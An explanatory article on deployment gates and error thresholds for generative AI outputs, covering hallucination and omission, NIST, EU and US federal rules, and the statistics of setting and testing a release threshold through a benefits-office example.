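# Deployment gates and performance thresholds against incorrect generative AI outputs

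## What a deployment gate is and which errors it is meant to stop

Generative AI systems sometimes produce incorrect text, images or other content. A deployment gate is a check that a system, or a single output from it, must pass before reaching users. A company might refuse to launch a customer-service chatbot until it answers a set of test questions well enough, or have staff check each AI-drafted letter before it goes out.

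The practice comes from software engineering, where teams use "quality gates" to check software before releasing it. Conventional software tests assume that a given input always produces the same output. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can answer the same question differently each time, and its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, argues that ordinary tests therefore miss faults such as unsupported claims. A gate for generative AI has to measure how often the system is wrong and compare that rate with a maximum acceptable rate.

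### Confabulation and omission

The generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the central error, which it calls "confabulation". The more common word is "hallucination", which some commenters told NIST attributes human traits to a machine. The definition covers false content that a system presents with confidence, output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the system generated earlier in the same context. NIST adds that a system may invent the reasoning or citations that appear to support its answer.

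The simplest error a deployment gate is meant to stop is a false statement of fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

According to Fortune (2025), a $290,000 report that Deloitte's Australian firm wrote for the Australian government cited academic papers that do not exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. In a revised version, the firm acknowledged using a generative AI system to help create the report, according to a later Fortune article.

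*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at UC San Diego Health in which ten physicians tried a tool that summarises patient records. One summary contradicted its source document by calling a patient's narrowed heart valve "moderate" when the cardiology note had graded it "severe". In a potentially harmful omission, a summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it summarised recorded this.

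The NIST definition covers the false birthday, the invented papers and the misreported diagnosis, but not the missing transplant assessment, because every sentence of that summary could be true. The phrase "diverge from the prompts or other input" could be stretched to cover an omission, but NIST does not mention omissions, and its examples all concern something the system wrote.

In the physicians' written comments on 147 summaries, Kahl and colleagues counted 46 mentions of missing information and five of hallucination. The tool ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at a time, so the ratio may not hold for current systems. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger evaluation with a smaller gap. Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission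 rate of 3.45%. Some medical researchers therefore treat omission as an error in its own right. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines it as the absence of information that was in the reference text and was necessary for safe care.

Severity matters as well as type. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning they could affect a patient's care. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found that individual errors had, on average, a low potential for harm. A gate that treats all errors alike will count many trivial ones against a system. It is more useful to count materially wrong answers, those with an error that could change what the user does, which includes harmful omissions but not harmless misspellings.

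### Why models make these errors

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. Text that fits these patterns can still be false. Kalai and Vempala (2023) quantified this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that can't be inferred from other facts. If a pretrained model is calibrated, roughly meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies, it will state falsehoods of this kind at a rate close to the share of such facts that occur exactly once in its training data, even if the data contain no errors. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% wrong. The theory sets no such minimum for arithmetic, or for facts that recur in the data, as references to published books and articles tend to, so invented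 citations are not statistically inevitable.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result by relating a model's error rate when it generates statements to its error rate when it classifies them as valid or erroneous. The classification test uses a mixture of half valid statements and half plausible errors, and classifies each statement by the probability the model assigns to it. The model's generation error rate is at least about twice its classification error rate, minus two corrections that are small when possible falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model is well calibrated. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help the score. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) points to evidence that models may also contradict a source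 document because they rely on whether a claim appeared in their training data instead of on the text supplied to them.

A deployment gate selects which versions of a system, or which of its answers, reach users, but does not change how the system produces those answers. It can lower the rate at which wrong answers reach people, but it cannot bring that rate to zero while keeping the system useful. Any error threshold above zero allows some errors by design, and the checks behind it miss others. Kalai and colleagues note that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but few organisations would want to deploy it.

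### Release gates and answer gates

A release gate is a check that determines whether a version of a system goes into use. Organisations run it before launch, and careful ones repeat it before each update. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing framework for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with other software), defines the gate as a mathematical function. Its inputs are the verdicts from a set of test scenarios and a measure of how much of the agent's possible behaviour the tests covered. Its output is a decision to deploy the agent, block it or send it for manual review.

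An answer gate checks each output while the system is in use and sends it, withholds it or passes it to a person. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of automated summaries of stroke operations, proposes a simple version that gives every generated statement a confidence score and flags or suppresses those that score below a set value. A system abstains when it declines to answer because its confidence is too low. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers without abstaining or calling in a person.

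The two gates rely on different evidence. Before a release, testers can use questions whose correct answers they know and spend days marking the responses. An answer gate checks answers that nobody has marked, so it has to rely on indirect signs of error. However, it can stop a single bad answer, whereas a release gate approves a whole version, including its wrong answers. An organisation that uses both should run its release test with the answer gate switched on, since that is the system people will use. If it later loosens the answer gate, the old test result no longer describes the system.

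### The parts of a gate

Maiorano describes a complete release gate for one company's internal marketing assistant, across 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases. The gate has five measures.

| Measure | What the gate calculates | Value needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of all tests with no recorded issue | At least 80% |
| Context preservation | Share of research tests with earlier conversation in which the assistant kept track of it | At least 90% |
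| Latency | Time within which 95% of responses arrive | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety | Share of safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Evidence coverage | Share of tests requiring document retrieval in which the answer shows its evidence | At least 80% |

Designing a gate starts with choosing which error to count. None of these five measures counts materially wrong answers. Evidence coverage comes closest, but its formula would still count an answer as covered if it cited a real document and misreported it. The measure was still useful, because Maiorano recalculated the decisions without it and found that the gate would have approved the two severely defective builds of the assistant.

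Maiorano's team collected test questions from staff use, from odd cases that surfaced in internal runs and from deliberate attempts to break the assistant. The collection grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. Such a collection can become outdated as the system acquires new behaviour. It can also become too similar to answers the team already knows to be good, and then it misses faults. In either case the tests stop resembling what users ask, a problem statisticians call distribution shift.

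The scorer decides whether each answer is right. It may be software, a person, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Software can reliably check that a citation is present, but it is less reliable at checking whether the source supports the claim. People can check this, but they disagree with each other, and the form they fill in affects what they report. In the San Diego trial, some physicians rated a summary positively on the vendor's form and then described its faults in the free-text box.

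The threshold is the value that the measurement must reach or stay below. Maiorano based most of his thresholds on the assistant's past performance. For example, evidence coverage had been 88–95% in earlier sessions, so a floor of 80% would separate a real breakdown from ordinary variation. This is a sensible way to detect deterioration, but it does not establish that the usual level is good enough for the people who rely on the answers. To judge that, somebody has to start from the harm that a wrong answer does.

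A gate uses a rule to turn scores into a decision. In Maiorano's gate, a build goes forward only if it meets all five thresholds. It goes back at once if any measure falls below a critical line, which could be set at 70% of the target. For evidence coverage, that line would be 56%. Builds between these two outcomes are put on hold. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) is a gate for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents and the model then answers from them. It applies its rule first to each test case and then to the whole run. The operator chooses whether each measure can block, call for review or only be recorded. Some failures, such as a missing required document or exposed personal data, block the item regardless of the operator's choices. A case with no measurements is marked "not evaluable", so that missing measurements are not mistaken for a good result.

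Someone has to decide the cases the rule leaves open. *AGO AI Quality Gate* calls its gate "an escalation mechanism, not an autonomous verdict". Builds held by Maiorano's gate go to the engineering team, which knows how to diagnose them but probably also has an interest in releasing its work. Whoever decides needs the authority to refuse release and enough time to examine the answers directly, because people tend to defer too much to a machine's output (automation bias).

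The last part of a gate is the response to a failure. In Maiorano's process, held and rejected builds lead to new test questions, which make the same fault easier to catch next time. A weaker process repeats the same test until the system passes, and because the output varies from run to run, a poor system may pass by luck. When an answer fails an answer gate, the user gets no answer or waits for a person, and the organisation needs enough staff to handle those questions.

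### False passes and false blocks

A gate makes a false pass when it approves a system or output that is in fact worse than the threshold allows, and a false block when it rejects one that is good enough. Users suffer most of the harm from a false pass. A false block wastes the organisation's time and money, and users are also worse off if their alternative is a long telephone queue.

A release test can pass a poor system or fail a sound one by chance, because it covers only a small part of what people will ask. A system that is slightly too poor may happen to get questions it handles well. If the number of test cases stays the same, raising the pass mark stops more poor systems but also fails more sound ones, and lowering it does the opposite. Adding test cases reduces the effect of chance, and both risks can then fall together. The settings of the *AgentAssay* gate include α and β, the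 usual symbols for the rates of these two errors that a statistical test will tolerate. An inconclusive test goes to manual review, which helps only if the reviewer has evidence that the test lacked.

An answer gate faces the same trade-off, with a different remedy. Wrong answers may tend to receive lower confidence scores than right ones, but their scores overlap, so any threshold will usually leave some wrong answers above it and some right ones below. More test examples help in choosing the threshold, but reducing the overlap requires a better signal, such as a second check of each answer against the source document.

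Adding test cases makes a faulty measurement look more precise without correcting it. This happens, for example, when the scorer misses omissions or the test questions are easier than the real ones.

### An example: the benefits office

Suppose a benefits office plans an assistant to answer 10,000 questions a month from people who receive benefits or want to apply. The assistant uses RAG to draw on the office's rules. The office will accept material errors in at most 2% of answers.

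An answer that gives too late a deadline for an appeal is materially wrong because the claimant may miss the real one. An answer that gives the correct general deadline but omits a shorter one that applies to the claimant's particular benefit is also materially wrong. A misspelt form title is not a material error if the claimant can still find the form.

For the release gate, the office's experienced caseworkers mark the assistant's answers to a sample of questions. The office makes a false pass if it launches an assistant whose true rate of materially wrong answers, across everything claimants ask, is above 2%. It makes a false block if it rejects one whose true rate is 2% or lower. The number of questions the caseworkers should mark and the number of wrong answers the assistant may give in the test depend on both the 2% limit and how large a risk of a false pass the office will accept.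 The office can also add an answer gate, which would send questions with less certain answers to a caseworker.

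## What official guidance and law ask for, and what organisations report doing

The main US and EU rules on testing AI before use let the organisation that builds or runs the system set the pass mark. The most direct official description of a release gate is in NIST's generative AI profile, a list of suggested actions. Action GV-1.3-002 is to establish minimum thresholds "for performance or assurance criteria" and review them as part of a "go/no-go" decision on deployment. NIST lists three risks for this action: confabulation, dangerous or hateful content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

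A performance criterion could be that at most 2% of answers are materially wrong. An assurance criterion usually concerns the evidence behind a system, for example that an outside team has reviewed it. Because NIST joined the two with "or", an organisation could arguably follow the suggestion without setting any limit on errors.

### NIST's supporting actions

Action MS-2.3-003 is to share test results with the people who have the authority to approve a release, because a threshold has little effect if they never see the results. In the benefits office, the responsible manager would receive the number of materially wrong answers, and preferably the answers themselves, before the launch decision.

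Action MS-2.5-001 is to avoid judging a system's abilities from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal tests. NIST lists professional licensing exams among its examples, since a model that passes one may still be unreliable in the profession. Action MS-2.5-003 is to check the sources and citations in a system's outputs, before deployment and during use. Such a check would have exposed the invented papers in Deloitte's report.

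Several less prominent actions would also strengthen a gate. People developing a model should not run the structured feedback exercises on it, such as deliberate attempts to break the system. An organisation should reassess the risks when it moves a model to a new domain, and should have a way to notice when staff start using it for untested purposes. If it cannot measure a risk, it should record why.

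In action GV-1.3-007, NIST advises organisations to plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. It labels this action with weapons information, information security and "information integrity", which includes the spread of false information, but not with confabulation. The action on sharing test results with the decision-maker also lacks the confabulation label. An organisation that searched the profile for actions on confabulation would find the threshold and the citation checks but miss the actions on halting and on sharing results.

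NIST warns in an appendix that current methods of testing before deployment, which these thresholds rely on, may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to real use. Benchmark scores may not hold in practice because small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's output, and people use these systems in very different settings. NIST suggests field tests that imitate the conditions of use. With large groups of users, testers can estimate how often a problem will occur.

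The profile is voluntary and sets no accuracy figure. In a companion playbook, NIST tells organisations to define their own acceptable limits for performance, such as limits on the distribution of errors, and to plan corrections for when a system exceeds them. By mid-2026, NIST had posted a notice on the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework*, the general framework to which the profile belongs, that it was revising the framework. The page still listed the July 2024 version of the profile.

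### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes a similar idea a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider (the company or body that develops the system or has it developed) to test the system before it goes on the market or into service. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A probabilistic threshold limits how often something may happen, as the benefits office's 2% limit does. Setting it beforehand prevents the provider from seeing a disappointing result and then choosing a threshold that the result meets.

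Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them, so a buyer can at least see what the provider measured. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Meeting these requirements for design and working arrangements does not establish that reviewers will catch errors; the experiments on human reviewers address that question.

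Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. A model that assessed claims would be on that list, but an assistant that only explained the rules probably would not, even though a claimant could lose the same money if it gave a wrong deadline. For most uses on the list, the provider assesses whether the system meets the requirements. Outside bodies assess many products, such as medical devices, that already needed independent approval under EU law.

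None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### US federal agencies

The main binding rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI are in memo M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It replaced M-24-10 and gave agencies 365 days, until April 2026, to put its minimum practices in place.

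The practices apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. Many agencies buy AI services without access to the underlying model or code. They can send questions to the service and observe the answers, or give test data to the vendor and receive the results. The first method is safer, because a vendor that has the test data can adjust its product to it.

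The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data and the possible harms. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs for it. The official considers the comments but does not have to follow them.

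The agency must monitor the system after launch and reassess it after any significant modification, including an update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. People affected by its decisions must have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

If a high-impact use does not comply with these practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. It also needs a plan to suspend a system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", which OMB does not define. An inspector could easily show that an agency had skipped its impact assessment, but could not show that a 4% error rate broke the rules unless the agency had set itself a lower limit.

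There are three ways around the minimum practices:

- **Classification.** OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but an agency official can decide in writing that a particular one is not. The agency's Chief AI Officer can reverse that decision.
- **Pilots.** A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies it. Where possible, people must be able to opt out, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.
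- **Waivers.** The Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must certify each waiver again every year and report it to OMB within 30 days of granting it.

Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of their decisions that a listed use is not high-impact. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the earlier memo already allowed waivers but that the explicit requirement to disclose them publicly is new.

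Suppose the benefits office belonged to a federal agency. In its memo, OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding requests for critical benefits or affects people's ability to apply for them. The office could argue that its assistant only gives information and that caseworkers make the decisions. A claimant who missed an appeal because of a wrong answer would have good reason to disagree. If the office's view prevailed, the memo would not require it to test the assistant, though the office could still keep its own 2% limit.

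The memo also covers health care that federal agencies provide, such as in Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. It does not apply to private or university hospitals. Its presumed high-impact uses include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, and the medically relevant functions of medical devices. A tool that summarises patient records, like the one tested in San Diego, would be a borderline case even in a federal hospital, because the hospital might argue that treatment is based on the physician's judgement rather than the summary. OMB partly addresses this by stating that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. That makes sense for summaries, since a physician who relies on one may never open the original note.

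A second memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, applies when agencies buy language models. It implements an executive order that requires these models to be truthful when users ask for facts and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. The memo's "minimum threshold" is a list of material that the agency must request from the vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. This material does not have to show that the model reaches a particular level of accuracy.

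Under M-26-04, an agency may ask vendors for more evidence, including benchmark scores for accuracy on clear and ambiguous questions, and may decide that public-facing models need it. The agency should also write the requirements into the contract so that it can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Who should set the number

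| Rules | Who sets the accuracy threshold | Who approves use | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation follows its own plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | The provider for most listed uses, an outside body for many products | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and national authorities can intervene |
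| OMB's M-25-21, high-impact AI | The agency, if it chooses to set one | The agency official who accepts the risk | The agency must stop a non-compliant use |
| OMB's M-26-04, purchased language models | Nobody is required to set one | The purchasing agency | The agency can end the contract if the vendor will not correct a violation |

The best argument for letting deployers set the maximum error rate is that the acceptable rate depends on the use. A 2% rate of material errors might be acceptable in first drafts of marketing copy but not in instructions for drug doses. The acceptable rate also depends on the alternative. If staff on a benefits telephone line gave materially wrong answers 5% of the time, a legal maximum of 2% would block an assistant with a 3% rate and leave claimants with the worse service. OMB's requirement to compare a system with the existing process allows for this.

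A single legal limit would also need a precise definition of the test. The Asgari evaluation of medical text found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, which would meet a limit of 2% per sentence. If errors were independent, the chance that a ten-sentence summary contained at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)¹⁰, or about 14%, which would fail a limit of 2% per summary. Real errors probably cluster in difficult cases, so the true figure could be lower. A legislator would still have to choose the unit, the severity of error that counts, the test questions and the scorer for every kind of use.

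The Trump administration's reason is speed. According to the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025), accountability for AI will follow the existing process for government IT "instead of creating new layers of approvals". This is reasonable for low-risk tools but less persuasive for generative AI that advises the public, because ordinary IT approval was not designed for software whose output varies so much.

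However, an organisation that sets its own threshold has a conflict of interest, because it wants to launch the system but also chooses which errors to count, which questions to ask and how many failures to tolerate. Like Maiorano, it may base the pass mark on what the system already achieves. OMB's independent reviewer offers some protection, but works for the agency that is launching the system.

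The Chief AI Officer's role adds to this conflict of interest. The White House fact sheet describes these officials as "change agents and AI advocates", and under M-25-21 they also decide on waivers from the testing requirement. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive in force since September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, even its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that these waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, have no expiry date and require no notice to Congress or the public.

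DHS waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting and publication duties should still apply when a waiver touches the minimum practices. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that this condition will restrain a determined officer. Both critics worry mainly about surveillance and civil liberties, but the same power would also let the officer exempt a generative tool from the directive's own testing requirements while promoting its use.

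Bowman also raised a problem with sharing models between agencies, a practice that both OMB and DHS encourage. One part of a department may build, test and review a model for one mission, and another may then adopt it for a different one. He was concerned that the privacy and civil rights analysis may no longer apply, and the same can happen with an accuracy test. For example, passing a test on housing benefit questions does not show that an assistant can answer questions about disability benefit accurately. This supports setting thresholds locally, provided that each new user of the model runs a new test.

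The objections to self-marking apply more strongly to secrecy than to local thresholds. A rule could let the deployer set the threshold but require it to record the figure before testing, publish it with the result, and have outsiders mark a sample of the answers. The EU Act contains the first requirement and, through the instructions for use, part of the second. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish their waivers, but its rules for high-impact AI do not require them to publish error thresholds or test results. The benefits office, for example, would publish its 2% limit, how many answers the caseworkers marked and how many were materially wrong. Readers could then use statistical theory to judge whether the sample was large enough.

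### What organisations report

Reports from federal agencies suggest that how a system is classified and whether there are enough staff can matter as much as how the rules are worded. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer risk management. A tool that summarises applications could affect who gets a job even if a manager makes the final choice. If agencies follow this reading, recruiters may use such a tool without the tests that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI.

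Staff shortages threaten the other safeguard, human review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture as saying that cuts make it untenable to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks or approves what an AI system does. This is one official's assessment and does not measure how much review the department has lost, but the time that review takes makes the concern plausible. If the benefits office's answer gate sent 10% of its 10,000 monthly questions to caseworkers, and each took six minutes, the office would need 100 hours of staff time a month. Checking every answer would take 1,000 hours, roughly the work of six or seven full-time employees. An office that had cut those posts would have to restrict the assistant to fewer questions, make claimants wait or let more answers through unchecked.

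These accounts come from individual agencies, and none gives the share of organisations that set an accuracy threshold before they use generative AI. A survey could easily overstate that share, because managers who had only tried a few prompts could truthfully say that they test their systems. To count working release gates, researchers would have to ask whether the organisation set a maximum error rate before the test, who had the authority to refuse the release, and what happened the last time a system failed the test.

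## Statistical theory: setting and testing a release threshold

An organisation that sets its own error limit has to choose a figure it can defend and then show that the AI system stays below it. It can base the figure on the costs of right and wrong answers, on the error rate of the people or existing system it plans to replace, or on a judgement that some errors are too severe to accept in exchange for savings.

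### Break-even cost

Suppose that each right answer gains b and each materially wrong answer loses c. If a share p of answers is materially wrong and the rest are right, the average value of an answer is (1 − p)b − pc. This is positive when p is below the break-even rate, b/(b + c). For the benefits office, suppose that a right answer saves £4 of staff time and a materially wrong one loses £100 on average. The break-even rate is then 4/104, or 3.8%.

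An assistant that is wrong 3.8% of the time only breaks even on average, so the office should aim well below that rate. At the office's limit of 2%, an answer is worth £1.92 on average, or £19,200 a month over 10,000 questions. This result depends heavily on the average loss c, which is usually harder to estimate than b. If c were £200, the break-even rate would be just under 2%, and an assistant at the office's limit would do slightly more harm than good.

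Rare but very costly errors make c especially hard to estimate. If one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to an eviction that costs £50,000, while the others still cost £100, the average loss rises to about £150 and the break-even rate falls to 2.6%. But a test of a few hundred questions would produce only a handful of wrong answers, almost certainly none of this kind, so the office would have to guess how common such errors are.

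The formula also does not account for who gains and who loses. The office saves the £4, but the claimant bears most of the £100. If the office counted only its own loss, say £20 to handle a complaint, it would calculate a break-even rate of 17%. Counting everyone's losses corrects this error, but the total can still be positive when a few claimants suffer ruinous losses.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a fuller calculation. They start with the value of the completed work and subtract the costs of running the model, repeating failed requests and paying human reviewers, and the expected cost of each type of failure. They leave out harms that have no defensible price, such as a severe clinical error, because adding a severity score to a sum of money gives a number with no meaningful unit. They instead set a maximum probability for each of these harms, and compare costs only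 among systems that stay within every maximum.

Abbas and colleagues also warn against ranking systems by value per dollar. In their example, one system completes 20% of requests at a cost of one cent per request, and another completes 90% at ten cents. If a completed request is worth a dollar, the first system produces $20 of value per dollar spent and the second produces $9. But the first system's net value is only 19 cents per request, compared with 80 cents for the second.

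### The error rate of the people it would replace

The break-even formula, as the office used it, compares the assistant with a caseworker who never makes mistakes. If staff are wrong a share h of the time, and their errors cost as much as the assistant's, the break-even rate becomes (b + hc)/(b + c). For a telephone line that is wrong 5% of the time, the break-even rate is 8.7%. The office could then justify replacing its staff with an assistant that was wrong 8% of the time, because its savings would outweigh the extra harm to claimants.

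Using the human error rate itself as the limit rules this out, since claimants are then no worse off on average. It also avoids putting a price on a wrong answer. But it accepts the existing service's standard, however poor.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when the time saved by using GPT-4 would outweigh the added errors in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Consultants did a task chosen to be beyond what GPT-4 could do well. Those working without it were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60.0% of the time. GPT-4 therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task but raised the error rate by 24.5 percentage points, so it saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes. The same calculation applies to newer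 models, though the figures would differ.

A human baseline is an estimate and has sampling error. If a supervisor checked 100 calls and found five materially wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for the staff's true error rate would be 1.6% to 11.3%. A 5% limit based on that check could be far too strict or far too loose. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the EU, recommends that human baselines be statistically robust.

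Published human baselines often lack the details readers need to judge them. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for the people taking the test. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, reports should give the number of human participants and any differences between their test and the model's. The benefits office could avoid most such differences by giving staff and the assistant the same questions and not telling markers whether a person or the assistant wrote each answer.

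### A fixed limit on severe errors

The office might decide that at most 0.1% of answers may state a wrong appeal deadline, regardless of the savings. To set such a limit, it first has to define which errors are severe. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes assigning each kind of information to a severity class before the test. The class depends on how the information is used. A date may be only moderately important in a search index but legally critical when it determines a filing deadline.

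*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a softer version, a "failure budget" for every 1,000 requests. A critical error counts as 3, a high-severity error as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. This is better than counting all errors equally, but one critical error still uses only as much of the budget as six low-severity ones. A system with few low-severity errors could therefore make more critical ones and still pass, unless critical errors have a separate limit.

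The main objection to fixed limits is that a low enough error rate can offset any finite loss. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), on AI code review, retracts an earlier argument that a lower error rate could never justify moving a system from reviewing to publishing. Even if a wrong publication causes 10,000 times the loss of a wrong review, an error rate 10,000 times lower gives the same expected loss. The larger loss therefore calls for a stricter threshold, not a ban. This argument is right in principle, and it means that a fixed limit depends on an unstated judgement about the size of the loss. In practice, a fixed limit is most useful where nobody can estimate the loss well enough to put it in a formula.

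The methods work best together. The office can apply its limit on severe errors first, then set the overall limit no higher than either the break-even rate or the human error rate. Its 2% limit is below both the 3.8% break-even rate and the telephone line's 5% error rate.

### What a test result can prove

One wrong answer to 100 test questions is weak evidence that a system's true error rate is below 2%. A system with a true error rate of 3% would give at most one wrong answer about 19% of the time.

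*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats approval as a hypothesis test. The tester starts by assuming that the system's true failure rate is at or above the limit, and approves the system only if the test result would be improbable under that assumption. At 95% confidence, a system exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, and a worse system has a smaller chance. The share of approved systems that are good enough also depends on how many good and bad systems the organisation tests, so it may not be 95%.

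The calculation uses the binomial distribution. If each of n answers independently has a probability p of being wrong, the probability of exactly k wrong answers is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With no errors allowed, the probability that a system at the 2% limit passes is simply 0.98ⁿ. This is 5.03% for 148 questions and 4.93% for 149, so the test needs 149. If the office allows up to three errors, it adds the probabilities of zero, one, two and three. The sum first falls below 5% at 386 questions, where it is 4.95%.

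Testers often use a quicker formula, in which the standard error of a rate p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this gives zero when a system makes no errors, even though the true rate is still uncertain. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

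Bowyer and colleagues find the exact binomial interval too cautious and prefer either an approximation called the Wilson interval or a Bayesian calculation. The choice hardly matters for a test with no errors. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all error rates as equally likely would need 148 clean answers instead of 149.

### Why good systems need large tests

Each test in this table supports the claim "at most 2% wrong" at 95% confidence.

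| Errors allowed | Questions needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% | 39% |
| 3 | 386 | 87% | 46% |

All four tests give almost the same protection against a system at the limit, but they differ greatly in how often they block good systems. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the office's limit, would fail the smallest test 53% of the time, because a single error is enough to block it. The 386-question test cuts that risk to 13%. It also stops bad systems more reliably, with a system whose true rate is 3% passing 0.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the smallest test.

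If caseworkers take six minutes to mark an answer, the larger test takes about 39 hours instead of 15. The extra 24 hours seem a small burden compared with rejecting a good assistant. A small test also creates pressure to cheat, because a team that believes its system is good and sees it fail by bad luck will want to rerun the test or relax the limit.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) requires designers to report a gate's rates of both false passes and false blocks. Designers can calculate the chance of a false block before the test with a power analysis, which NAAIMES recommends for choosing the number of test items. A system only moderately better than the limit needs a much bigger test. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would need nearly 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of passing.

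### Very low error rates and the rule of three

If a test of n cases finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate p is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The probability of finding no errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small, and this equals 5% when np is about 3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the rule. Lonkar gives the exact upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

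| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean answers needed | Marking time at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2% wrong | 149 | 15 hours |
| At most 1% wrong | 299 | 30 hours |
| At most 0.1% wrong | 2,995 | 300 hours |
| At most 0.01% wrong | 29,956 | 3,000 hours |

These are minimum sizes, and a single error fails the test. In every row, a system whose true error rate is a quarter of the limit has only about a 47% chance of passing. The office's proposed limit of 0.1% on wrong appeal deadlines would therefore need at least 2,995 marked answers, and considerably more to give a good assistant a reasonable chance of passing.

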